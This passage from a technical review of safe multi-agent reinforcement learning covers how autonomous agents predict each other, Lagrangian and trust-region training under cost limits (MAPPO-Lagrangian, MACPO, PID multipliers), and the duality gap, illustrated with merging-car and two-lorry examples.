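| Observed frequency | 0.90 | 0.50 | 70% |
| Mean of the distribution | 0.83 | 0.30 | 43% |
| Value that q exceeds with 95% probability | 0.64 | 0.14 | 5% |

If the budget limits the average collision rate over all drivers with a record like this one, the mean of the distribution is enough, because the rate p(1 − q) is linear in q, and p can be 0.30. If the limit has to hold for this particular driver with high confidence, p drops to 0.14. More data raises this cautious value slowly, to about 0.31 after 90 yields in 100 encounters. These figures depend on the starting assumption, and would be higher for a car that had previously met mostly courteous drivers.

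*Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) builds this kind of uncertainty into a planner. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function, giving a mean and a standard deviation at every point. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. In the paper's main example, rovers explore Mars, and the unknown function is the reward at each location, which depends on altitude.

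The planner predicts the other rovers' actions from the reward estimated by the Gaussian process. It assumes that all rovers have the same reward function, so it can use this estimate to calculate how valuable each action would be to another rover. It models that rover as usually choosing more valuable actions, with some randomness and some tendency to explore unfamiliar ground, and it fits the strength of both to observed moves. Finally, it calculates an upper bound on the probability that the rover will make a dangerous move.

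The merging example shows how a simplified version of the bound works. Suppose the other driver's estimated value is 2 for yielding and 0 for not yielding, and the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to its value. The probability of not yielding is then 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. If the value of yielding could be off by 1 in either direction, the cautious calculation lowers it from 2 to 1 and gets 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, so the highest permitted p falls from 0.42 to 0.19.

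Zhu and colleagues put one such rover among 19 others that made no effort to avoid collisions. When it aimed to collect reward, it was safer than three learning baselines and earned more, including against one that assumed the others moved at random. When it aimed to explore, it was much safer than a single-agent safe planner but visited slightly fewer new places. The safety threshold was loose by road standards, since an action counted as safe if the lower bound on its probability of avoiding joint danger at that step was at least 70%.

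The range includes uncertainty about the terrain, but the planner uses single best estimates for the other rover's randomness and curiosity, and assumes that both rovers share the same reward. A rover with a different mission could therefore behave in ways that fall well outside the calculated bound. Zhu and colleagues list the shared reward as a strong assumption. They also note that their planner checks only the next step, so it can reach a state where a collision is unavoidable.

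Adaptive conformal inference makes weaker assumptions, because it adjusts the range using past errors. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, use it for a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot draws a circle around each predicted position and later checks whether the pedestrian ended up inside. The basic rule for the radius r is

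r ← r + η(m − α)

where m is 1 if the pedestrian was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 10 centimetres, each miss widens the circle by 9 centimetres and each hit shrinks it by 1. The radius stops drifting when about one prediction in ten misses. The full method runs several step sizes at once and favours whichever has worked best recently.

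The rule doesn't require a theory of why pedestrians move as they do. But it controls the miss rate only over the long run, and it reacts only after a miss. If a calm crowd suddenly starts to run, the circles will be too small at first, when the robot most needs them to be large enough.

### Types of driver and depths of reasoning

Human drivers usually judge quickly whether another driver is patient or pushy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* that self-driving cars also need to recognise how aggressive other drivers are.

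A type-based model stores a short list of driver models and updates the probability of each one as evidence arrives. Suppose patient drivers yield 98% of the time, pushy ones yield 80%, and the two are equally common. After nine yields in ten, Bayes' rule gives a 38% probability that the driver is patient and a 62% probability that the driver is pushy. The average probability of yielding, q, is then 0.87, so p can be 0.38. This is higher than the 0.30 from the uniform starting point because the list includes no drivers who rarely yield.

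The benefit of that extra freedom depends on how well the listed types match real drivers. If the real driver yields half the time, the probability of the pushy type rises with more observations, since it is the closer of the two types. The car then goes in 25% of encounters and crashes in 12.5%. The model's probabilities don't show that the list is wrong, because they compare the listed types only with each other.

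Types can also describe how deeply people reason about one another. In a level-k model, a level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects, a level-1 driver responds to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver responds to level-1 drivers, and so on. Applied to the merge, with a gap that looks big enough if the approaching car stands still, this gives:

| Level | Merging driver | Main-road driver |
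|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes | Does not yield |
| 1 | Waits | Yields |
| 2 | Goes | Does not yield |
| 3 | Waits | Yields |

The predicted action reverses at each level, so misjudging the other driver's level by one produces the opposite prediction. For example, a level-2 merging driver goes because it expects a level-1 driver on the main road to yield. If the other driver is actually at level 2, that driver also goes and the cars collide. Practical models soften this reversal by letting drivers make imperfect choices.

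Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, inferred these levels from recordings of real drivers in forced merges. Their method calculates the expected value of each action by averaging over the predicted policy of the other driver, who is assumed to reason one level lower. It updates the probability of each level with Bayes' rule while estimating how much each driver cares about progress, comfort and safety. They fitted the model to 30 interactions and tested it on another 15.

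The model reproduced drivers' decisions about whether to yield with an accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a version that put everyone at level 1 and 0.6 for one that fixed the leader and follower roles in advance. With two drivers per interaction, these figures would correspond to 28, 22 and 18 correct decisions out of 30, so the ranking is believable but the exact accuracies are uncertain. In one test case, the level-1 version had both drivers begin by yielding, which produced a deadlock that did not occur in the recording.

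According to the fitted preferences, merging drivers balanced progress, comfort and safety, while drivers already in the lane put more weight on progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues interpret this as drivers with right of way leaving safety to the others. A planner that assumes all drivers care equally about safety would therefore tend to overestimate q for the cars already in the lane, which a merging vehicle has to avoid.

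The method assumes that a driver's level stays constant during an interaction. Tian and colleagues noticed that this may be wrong at the start of a merge, when drivers seem to compete briefly for the dominant role. This is also when a merging car most needs a prediction and has the least evidence to base it on.

### Crowds and graphs

None of these models scales easily to a city. Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* that estimating other agents' policies works badly in large systems, and they use a mean-field model instead. This model stores the distribution μ, the proportion of agents in each state. It treats all agents as identical, so they share a single policy, which chooses each agent's action from that agent's state and μ.

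The safety constraint applies to the distribution at every step:

h(μ) ≥ C

For instance, h could measure how spread out the agents are, so that the constraint prevents overcrowding. The algorithm learns how the agents move from data and keeps a range around its predictions. It then looks for policies that satisfy the constraint even under pessimistic assumptions within that range. Jusup and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated ride-hailing fleet, using vehicle trajectories from Shenzhen. The aim was to serve busy areas without abandoning quiet ones.

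The constraint suits that purpose well but would do little to prevent collisions. In a fleet of 1,000 taxis, two that meet at a junction make up 0.2% of the distribution μ, so a crash between them hardly changes it. Assuming that all agents are identical also removes the difference between patient and pushy drivers, on which the merging car's safety depends.

A graph represents agents individually but links only those that need to consider each other. Wang and colleagues adopt a definition of interaction that could determine which agents to link. Two road users interact if the possibility that both will soon want the same space affects how each behaves. Cars on different arms of a junction with traffic lights usually do not interact in this sense, so a model could omit the link between them.

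*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) presents CG-CMARL, a method that combines a safety constraint with a graph linking every pair of agents. For each pair, one function estimates future reward and another estimates a safety score, which is negative when collisions are likely. All pairs share the same two functions, so a larger team doesn't need more networks. With ten agents and five actions each, there are nearly ten million joint actions, but only 45 pairs with 25 action combinations each.

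To choose actions, the method multiplies each pair's safety score by an adjustable weight λ and adds the result to the pair's reward estimate. In the paper's example, one action has a reward of 10 and a safety score of −5, while another has 9 and −1. The first is better when λ is 0, but when λ is 0.5 the totals are 7.5 and 8.5, so the second is better. The agents then send their neighbours messages listing the best value the pair could achieve for each action the recipient could take. After several rounds, each agent picks the action with the highest total. This finds the best joint action if the graph has no loops, and usually an approximation if it does.

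In the test task, 3, 4, 6 or 10 agents had to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues obtained a range of trade-offs between coverage and safety from one model by changing λ after training. With three agents, the useful settings gave 70–82% coverage and 93–99% safety, and no baseline did as well on both measures. The comparison somewhat favours CG-CMARL, because most baselines had only three fixed penalty settings. With ten agents, MAPPO achieved similar coverage at some settings, though its results varied much more.

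CG-CMARL estimates safety by assuming that every agent will pursue reward and ignore collisions from the next step onwards. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues call this conservative because the real agents also try to avoid each other, but their results suggest that it isn't always. When λ was 5 or more, agents made erratic evasive moves that could cause new collisions, and a safety function trained on reward-seeking behaviour has no examples of such moves.

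The theory also requires each agent's next state to depend only on its own state and action. This excludes robots that push a shared package and cars that knock each other off course. The method has agents coordinate by exchanging messages, so a human driver can't be one of its nodes.

### Learned agent models inside constrained learners

Most research on agent modelling measures only reward, and the standard constrained algorithms have no separate predictor of the other agents. At least three recent systems combine agent modelling with constraints, but only one of them trains several agents.

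Shmueli and Shperberg's CA-MAMBA learns a simulator of the whole team, including each agent's cost, and trains the policies mostly on simulated episodes. Each agent's part of the model receives its teammates' previous actions and internal states, so it can account for what they have just done but not for what they are about to do.

Errors in such a model can make a policy appear safer than it is. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the gap between simulated and real cost is the sum of two errors, averaged over the states that the real team visits. The first is the error in the predicted immediate cost, and the second is the error in expected future cost caused by predicting the next state wrongly. Overestimating q, as the merging car did earlier, produces such a gap even if the model predicts the cost of a crash exactly. CA-MAMBA therefore uses real episodes to adjust its weight on cost.

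In battles in the video game StarCraft, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 of 24 combinations of task and limit, given equal amounts of real experience. In the median case, the better of those two algorithms needed 10 to 20 times as much experience to match it. But CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 limits that allowed some casualties and none of the limits that allowed no casualties. The agents were teammates that had trained together, so these results don't show how well the model would predict an unfamiliar agent.

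Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, train one car among simulated traffic. Several networks predict the next state and its cost, and disagreement between them indicates that the situation is unfamiliar. The model borrows the idea of level-k reasoning, with each level taking the previous level's forecast as an extra input. This refines a forecast of the whole scene and doesn't identify how deeply any particular driver reasons. When uncertainty is high, the system looks fewer steps ahead. It limits a risk score,

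f = β × predicted cost + (1 − β) × uncertainty

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a predicted cost of 0.1 with uncertainty of 0.5 has the same score as 0.3 with 0.3. The score makes the car more careful in unfamiliar situations, but a limit on f doesn't translate into a maximum collision rate. Hu and colleagues report fewer collisions and violations than their baselines, which included human drivers.

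Yao and colleagues' pedestrian robot is also a single learner, but their experiments come closest to showing how much the agent model contributes. A robot that used predicted pedestrian positions without uncertainty estimates collided in 7.33% of trials. Adding the estimates to its inputs reduced this to 5.92%. The full method, which also limits how far the robot intrudes into the circles around pedestrians, reduced it to 2.93%, although trips took about 31% longer than with the estimates alone. Replacing the learned predictor with one that assumes pedestrians keep walking at their current velocity gave a collision rate of 3.73%. That difference of 0.8 percentage points is smaller than the variation reported for the constant-velocity version, so in this test the constraint and the uncertainty estimates mattered more than the sophistication of the predictor.

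## Training under a constraint with multipliers and trust regions

An estimate of how other agents behave helps prevent collisions only once training turns it into a policy that keeps cost within a set limit. Many safe MARL algorithms do this by penalising cost with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. Others reject any policy update whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, and keep each update within a small trust region so that the prediction stays accurate. Gu and colleagues introduced multi-agent versions of both approaches, MAPPO-Lagrangian using multipliers and MACPO using trust regions. Most later studies use these two algorithms as baselines.

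### A price on cost

The pricing approach combines reward and cost in one objective, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

As before, J is expected reward, C is expected cost and d is the budget. The Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative, is the amount by which L falls for each unit of expected cost. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes L when λ is chosen to minimize it.

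This recovers the original constraint. If a policy exceeds the budget, increasing λ lowers L without limit, so that policy can't be the solution. If a policy is within the budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those within the budget.

In practice the algorithm alternates between two small steps, where θ stands for the policy's parameters and each η is a step size:

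θ ← θ + η_θ × gradient of (J − λC)

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The policy climbs reward minus λ times cost, while λ rises when cost is over budget and falls when it is under. (With several agents, even the best price may fail to produce the best policy within the budget, because of the duality gap that the next section explains.)

Suppose the cost stays at 0.10, the budget is 0.05 and η is 2. Then λ rises by 2 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.1 per step, or by 1.0 in ten steps.

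Whether that is fast enough depends on how high λ has to go. If the merging car gets a reward of 1 each time it goes, and crashes count only as cost, the part of the Lagrangian that depends on p is p − λp(1 − q). Its slope in p is 1 − λ(1 − q), which at q = 0.9 stays positive until λ reaches 10. A car that starts by always going will therefore keep doing so for 100 steps, colliding in 10% of encounters.

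The value of λ at which the slope changes sign, 1/(1 − q), depends on the other driver. It is 10 at q = 0.9 and 5 at q = 0.8. When q is 0.95 or higher, always going stays within the budget, so λ can fall to 0. The algorithm doesn't have to estimate q to find where the slope changes sign, because the measured cost already reflects what the other driver did. In this sense the multiplier adapts to other agents without a model of them, but only while training continues.

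### Overshoot, oscillation and PID control

When λ reaches 10, the merging car is still going every time, so cost is over budget and λ keeps rising. Suppose each policy update changes p by 0.1 times the slope. By the time p has fallen to 0.5, where the collision rate is exactly 5%, λ is about 12.2. λ then starts to fall, but p keeps falling too because λ is still above 10. λ gets back to 10 just as p reaches 0, and then the process runs in reverse.

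A full cycle takes about 140 updates, during which the collision rate swings between 0 and 10%. The rate averages about 5%, but it is above the allowed limit half the time.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain these swings using control theory. The ordinary update makes λ a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. A running total responds late, and it stays high after the violation has ended. Their remedy is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in industrial control:

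λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·D)

Here, I is the running total of C − d, with a floor at zero. D is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. The three K values, called gains, set the strength of each term, and setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the ordinary update.

The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears with it. With K_P = 20 added to the merging example and K_I = 2 as before, λ reaches 10 after 90 steps instead of 100. More importantly, p then falls only to about 0.26, rises back to about 0.62 and settles near 0.5. The derivative term can raise λ while cost is still rising towards the budget, which helps to prevent the first overshoot.

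Stooke and colleagues tested this on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which one simulated robot has to reach goals without touching hazards. The ordinary multiplier caused oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the environments, and proportional control removed most of both problems. A much larger K_I also stopped the oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

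Later results are less encouraging. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. When *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied only the derivative gain on the CarPush task, the violation rate went from 51% at a gain of 1 to almost 100% at 0.001. *LOCU* (2026) found that training with several constraints on one policy was stable only in a narrow range of settings, which is worrying for multi-agent training, where each agent may have its own budget. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised problem for methods with a single multiplier.

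A multiplier that changes quickly can also stop agents from learning the task at all. Shmueli and Shperberg tried several rules for setting the multiplier in a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight, with a limit of no casualties. Their own rule puts reward and cost advantages on the same scale, so a multiplier of 1 weights them equally.

| Pricing rule | Average cost (maximum 8) | Battles won |
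|---|---|---|
| No price | 5.28 | 63% |
| Ordinary multiplier, ending at 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| PID | 8.00 | 0% |

The PID controller used gains chosen for robot tasks, and its multiplier passed 8 within 600 steps. Because the multiplier was too high, the agents learned to avoid combat until time ran out. The cost rule also counts surviving units if enemies remain, so the agents ended up with the highest possible cost.

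### MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO-Lagrangian gives each agent a multiplier for each of its budgets. With one budget, the agent learns from a combined advantage:

combined advantage = reward advantage − λ × cost advantage

At p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, going has a reward advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. The combined advantage is 0.3 when λ is 4 and −0.1 when λ is 12, so training makes the car go more often in the first case and less often in the second.

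The size of each update also needs a limit, because the agents collected their experience with their old policies. The algorithm uses the same "clipped" update as MAPPO, which removes the incentive to move the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities outside a set range. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, this range was 0.8 to 1.2, so a car with p = 0.5 would gain nothing from moving p above 0.6 or below 0.4 in one round.

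The agents update one at a time, in a new random order each round. After each update, the algorithm multiplies the recorded reward advantages by the ratio for that agent's actions, so the next agent learns as if its predecessor had already been using the new policy. Suppose the main-road car updates first and lowers q from 0.90 to 0.88. Encounters in which it yielded now count 0.98 times as much, and those in which it didn't count 1.2 times as much.

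In the published pseudocode, however, this correction applies to reward but not to cost. The merging car's reward estimate accounts for the main-road car's new policy, but its cost estimate still assumes that q is 0.90. At p = 0.5, the estimated collision rate is therefore 5%, when the true rate is now 6%. The error is small and lasts only until the agents collect new experience, but the estimate understates the collision risk whenever the other car has become less careful.

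Gu and colleagues also note that, early in training, their five update steps per round may be too few to solve the constrained problem exactly. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes more generally that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee that hard constraints are met. However, it is easy to implement and usually needs less computation than MACPO.

### MACPO

MACPO extends constrained policy optimisation, a single-agent method that Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each agent in turn chooses a change Δθ to its policy parameters by solving a simplified problem:

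maximise g·Δθ

subject to C + b·Δθ ≤ d and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ

The vectors g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and the first two lines use them to approximate both as linear near the current policy. The last condition limits how far the policy can move. It approximates a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The matrix H describes how strongly the action probabilities respond to the parameters. The policies that satisfy this condition form the trust region, where the linear approximations should be reasonably accurate.

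In the merging example, suppose p = 0.4 and q = 0.9, so the collision rate is 4%. Raising p by 0.1 adds one percentage point, so the cost condition allows p to rise to 0.5. With the KL limit of 0.0065 from the paper's MuJoCo experiments, p can rise only to about 0.46 in this round. In the next round, the cost condition is the tighter limit and stops p at 0.5.

Because the predictions are approximate, MACPO checks each proposed step against recorded experience and shrinks it until the estimated reward improves and the estimated costs satisfy the limits. An agent can still exceed a cost limit. If it does, it takes a recovery step that ignores reward and lowers cost as much as the trust region allows. For example, one such step would lower p from 0.6 to about 0.54.

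### What the guarantee assumes about the other agents

Gu and colleagues derive an idealised version of MACPO from an upper bound on each agent's cost. Write π for the old joint policy and π′ for the new one. With one cost per agent, the bound is

Cᵢ(π′) ≤ Cᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(πᵢ′) + νᵢ [D(π₁, π₁′) + … + D(πₙ, πₙ′)]

The surrogate Lᵢ predicts how agent i's own policy change affects its cost. It uses the states that the old policies visited and assumes that everyone else acts as before, so it doesn't depend on the others' new policies. Their changes appear only in the final sum. Each D is the KL divergence between an agent's old and new policies in the state where it is largest, and the weight is

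νᵢ = 4γ × (largest absolute cost advantage of agent i) / (1 − γ)²

The sum measures how far each policy moves but not in which direction. A main-road car that starts to yield more often can add as much to the merging car's penalty as one that starts to yield less.

The idealised algorithm limits how far each agent's policy can change according to the slack in the other agents' budgets. If one agent is at its limit, the agents that update before it cannot change their policies. Gu and colleagues conclude that every joint policy during training satisfies every constraint and that reward never falls.

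This guarantee covers only partners that follow the same procedure and keep their own policy changes small, so it does not extend to human drivers. It also requires a starting policy that satisfies every constraint and exact estimates of all the advantages.

The merging example also reveals a gap in the proof, which applies a single-agent theorem to the joint policy. That should require the cost advantage of each joint action, but the proof uses agent i's own cost advantage, which averages over the others' old behaviour. Suppose the main-road car always yields, so q = 1, and the simulator records any crash in the next state. Every action of the merging car then has zero expected cost, so its cost advantages are all zero, and so is νᵢ. If q then drops to 0.9 while p stays at 0.5, the cars collide in 5% of encounters, even though the bound allows no increase in cost.

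A surrogate that averaged over all agents' new actions would restore the bound, but an agent that updates early can't calculate that surrogate because it doesn't know what the later agents will do.

The penalty would be hard to use in any case. With γ = 0.99, νᵢ is 39,600 times the largest cost advantage. If that advantage is 0.1, an agent that moves by the full 0.0065 adds about 26 to the bound, more than 500 times a budget of 0.05.

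The practical version of MACPO therefore drops the penalty and the limits based on other agents' slack. It averages the KL divergence over sampled states instead of taking the maximum. It still constrains agent i's own predicted cost, but the constraint has no term for how the other agents will change in the same round.

During training, the practical algorithm corrects for errors using the new experience that the agents collect after each round. If a partner's change has raised an agent's cost, the next update has less room under the cost limit or becomes a recovery step to reduce that cost.

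### Experiments on shared robot bodies

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a benchmark they built on the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each team of agents controls a single robot, with its joints divided among them. In "Ant 2×4", for example, two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot. The Ant had to move through a corridor, with a cost of 1 at each step if it came within 1.8 metres of a wall or fell over. The two-legged HalfCheetah had to stay away from moving bombs.

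Over five training runs per task, both algorithms reduced costs to about zero, even when the starting policies were unsafe. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO. No algorithm earned more reward than HAPPO, which ignores cost, but HAPPO exceeded the cost limits.

These were the first results of their kind, and later tests of the same algorithms have been more mixed. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) replaced the obstacles with a speed limit. Across eight combinations of robot and team, MACPO exceeded the benchmark's default cost limit of 25 on four, and MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on one. MACPO's cost was 32.06 on HalfCheetah with two agents, so its guarantee of staying within the limit in every round did not hold for the approximate algorithm.

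Shmueli and Shperberg tested CA-MAMBA, which trains policies mostly inside a learned simulator, on three of the speed-limit tasks. They set much tighter limits than the default. The table lists reward, then cost, each averaged over three runs.

| Method and real steps | Ant 2×4, limit 0.2 | Ant 4×2, limit 1 | HalfCheetah 2×3, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-MAMBA, slow multiplier, 1 million | 2268 / 24.3 | 1241 / 2.5 | 1973 / 18.2 |
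| CA-MAMBA, multiplier ten times faster, 1 million | 1618 / 4.1 | 1559 / 4.2 | 1481 / 4.6 |
| CA-MAMBA, PID, 1 million | 1289 / 0.9 | 1417 / 2.4 | 2271 / 5.2 |
| MACPO, 10 million | 859 / 1.2 | 1098 / 3.4 | 1317 / 5.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, 10 million | 1549 / 0.1 | 1723 / 0.4 | 1138 / 0.1 |

On HalfCheetah, CA-MAMBA with the faster multiplier met the limit and earned more reward than either older method, using a tenth of the real experience. This result is somewhat fragile, since the same runs were over the limit at 800,000 and 900,000 steps. CA-MAMBA did not meet the limit on either Ant task with any of its three penalty rules. MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit on all three tasks after 10 million steps, and earned more reward than MACPO on both Ant tasks.

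On HalfCheetah, the multiplier seems to be a bigger problem than the learned simulator. With the multiplier fixed at 1, all six runs met the cost limit of 5, and average reward was about the same as with the slowly updated multiplier, which led to a cost 3.6 times the limit. Without a multiplier, the cost was 474.

However, the simulator underestimated the agents' cost in 17 of the 18 runs that Shmueli and Shperberg checked. When they set the multiplier using simulated cost instead of cost from real episodes, the average cost on HalfCheetah ended at 87, above the limit of 25, although the runs varied widely.

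An algorithm that needs less real experience can still do more harm during training. With a cost limit of 25, CA-MAMBA's cost on Ant 2×4 rose to 83 at 800,000 steps before falling back to 17 at a million. Its total cost above the limit over the million steps was greater than MACPO's. CA-MAMBA also runs more slowly, taking about 4.5 hours for a million steps on HalfCheetah, compared with 1.1 for MACPO and 0.7 for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

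These policies can depend heavily on information from their partners. When CA-MAMBA's agents acted without their usual messages from teammates on HalfCheetah, with a cost limit of 25, average reward fell from 2527 to 982 and average cost rose from 17 to 64, again with wide variation. Removing the messages made little difference on Ant 4×2.

As in Li and Azizan's tests, the agents here are parts of one body and always train together. No experiment replaces one part's controller with one trained separately, which would be the closest equivalent to meeting an unfamiliar driver.

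### Agents that announce their intentions

If agents can communicate while they act, they need to predict each other less. In the merging example, suppose the main-road car yields 90% of the time and announces each decision in advance. The merging car can then go whenever the other car is about to yield, so it goes in 90% of encounters and never collides. Without the announcement, it may go only half the time and still collides in 5% of encounters.

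Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, add this kind of communication to a method with a Lagrange multiplier. Each agent estimates the probability of a hazard in the next few steps. If it exceeds a threshold, the agent posts an entry on a shared blackboard containing

- a short summary of its own state;
- a learned vector that represents its intentions;
- a yield flag between 0 and 1;
- its estimated hazard probability.

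Every agent then reads up to three entries from the others, choosing those whose state summaries are most similar to its own. It picks its action using these entries and its own observations. A small penalty on posting and an adjustable threshold keep the blackboard from filling with routine messages.

Training fits the hazard estimate to a label that records whether a cost above a set level followed within the chosen number of steps. The yield flag has no such label, and nothing in the training objective requires an agent with a high flag to give way. The flag's meaning therefore depends on what the agents have learned to do with it, so a car from another manufacturer couldn't rely on a value of 0.9 to mean that the sender will give way.

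Patel and Truong tested Co2PO on speed-limit tasks with a budget of 25, using three training runs per task. They scored each method by its best average reward at any checkpoint that stayed within the budget. On this measure, Co2PO beat MAPPO-Lagrangian by about 7% on the four Ant and HalfCheetah tasks. The blackboard seems to account for most of that gain. Without it, Co2PO's score on HalfCheetah 2×3 fell from 2054 to 1907, almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1904.

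Posting at every step also lowered the score, to 1915, so more communication wasn't better. On Ant 4×2, removing the direct training of the hazard estimate hurt results the most. The score dropped from 1468 to 566, and the final cost rose from 11 to 28, above the budget.

The extra reward came with more violations. During training, Co2PO's average cost peaked at 126 to 154 on these four tasks, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's never went above 4. Between 29% and 45% of Co2PO's evaluation episodes were over budget, and none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's were. Patel and Truong present the early violations as a deliberate trade for faster learning and acknowledge that they would be unacceptable in some real systems.

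The harder tests were navigation tasks in which several agents move through a shared space with hazards. These tasks are closer to traffic than those in which each agent controls part of one robot's body. On the two harder versions, no method met the cost budget of 25, and Co2PO finished with average costs of 79 and 71.

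## Where multiplier methods break down with several agents

A multiplier method searches for a weight on cost, called the multiplier, such that the policy with the highest reward minus weighted cost is also the best policy within the cost limit. With a single agent, the right multiplier always gives the best reward achievable within the limit. With several agents that randomise independently, it can give a reward they cannot achieve within the limit, even if each agent knows exactly how the others behave.

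### Two lorries and one budget

Suppose two lorries from the same company each choose a fast or a slow road without knowing the other's choice. They share the following rewards and costs.

| | Second lorry fast | Second lorry slow |
|---|---|---|
| First lorry fast | Reward 2, cost 1 | Reward 0, cost 0 |
| First lorry slow | Reward 0, cost 0 | Reward 1, cost 0 |

The average cost must not exceed 0.5. If the first lorry goes fast with probability x and the second with probability y, then

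J = 2xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) and C = xy

The best they can do independently is x = y = √0.5, or about 0.71. They then both go fast on half of all trips and both go slow on about 9%. On the remaining 41%, one goes fast and the other slow, and they earn nothing, so the average reward is only 1.09.

The two agents do better if they share a coin toss. If both go fast on heads and slow on tails, they always choose the same speed. The average cost is still 0.5, but the reward is 1.5.

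The multiplier method maximises J − λ(C − 0.5) for each multiplier λ, then picks the λ that makes this maximum smallest. "Both fast" scores 2 − 0.5λ and "both slow" scores 1 + 0.5λ, and for any λ one of these is the best option. The larger of the two scores is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 1.5, so the dual value is 1.5. Under strong duality, the dual value would equal the best reward within the budget. Here it is about 0.41 higher, and this difference is the duality gap.

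The size of the gap depends on the budget.

| Budget | Best reward, independent choices | Best reward, shared coin (also the dual value) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 1.09 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.75 | 0.23 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

When the budget is below about 0.44, independent lorries do best by never using the fast road, because they lose more on the trips where they split up than they gain on the fast trips.

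### Why one agent has no gap

The usual proof for a single agent describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This is its occupation measure:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of the entries of the occupation measure ν. If a single agent can achieve two occupation measures, it can also achieve any mixture of them, so the set of achievable measures is convex. The Lagrangian is also linear in ν and in λ, so by a standard minimax theorem, maximising over policies first gives the same value as minimising over the multipliers λ first.

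Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out what changes when the agents must randomise independently. The occupation measure then has to satisfy an extra equation for every agent i:

ν(s, a) · ν(s) = ν(s, aᵢ) · ν(s, a₋ᵢ)

Here ν(s) is the total for state s, ν(s, aᵢ) is the part in which agent i takes action aᵢ, and ν(s, a₋ᵢ) is the part in which the others take a₋ᵢ. The shared coin toss fails this test. The left side is 0.5, the frequency of "both fast", but the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because each lorry goes fast half the time.

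The equation contains products of unknowns, so its solution set is not convex. "Always both fast" and "always both slow" each satisfy it, but an even mixture of them does not. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, although such algorithms exist for one agent with constraints and for a cooperative team without them.

Their proof that the gap can be positive also explains what it measures. Once λ is fixed, the budget is just part of the reward, and the agents face an ordinary cooperative problem. Such a problem always has an optimal policy with no randomness, and agents can follow that policy without coordinating their random choices. The dual value is therefore the same whether or not they can coordinate. If they can, the team is effectively one agent with a large set of actions, so strong duality holds. It follows that

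duality gap = best reward with coordinated randomness − best reward with independent randomness

with both rewards subject to the budget. The gap is zero if at least one of the best coordinated policies happens to be a product policy. Chen and colleagues construct a game with a gap of 0.75, and note that the gap can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### What a correct forecast can't fix

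Suppose the first lorry knows that the second goes fast with probability 0.71. Going fast earns the first lorry 1.41 on average and going slow earns 0.29, so it goes fast as often as the budget allows, also with probability 0.71. Although its forecast is perfect, the pair still earn only 1.09 on average.

The first lorry would need to know what the second will do on this particular trip. If the second tossed a fair coin and radioed the result, the first could copy its choice and they would earn 1.5. The merging car had a different problem. It collided too often because its estimate of the other driver was wrong.

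The gap also disappears if the second lorry's behaviour is fixed. If a human driver goes fast on 71% of trips whatever happens, the first lorry faces a single-agent problem and strong duality holds. The gap therefore matters most for a fleet whose policies are trained together, which is also where a shared signal is easiest to arrange.

### How learning behaves in the lorry game

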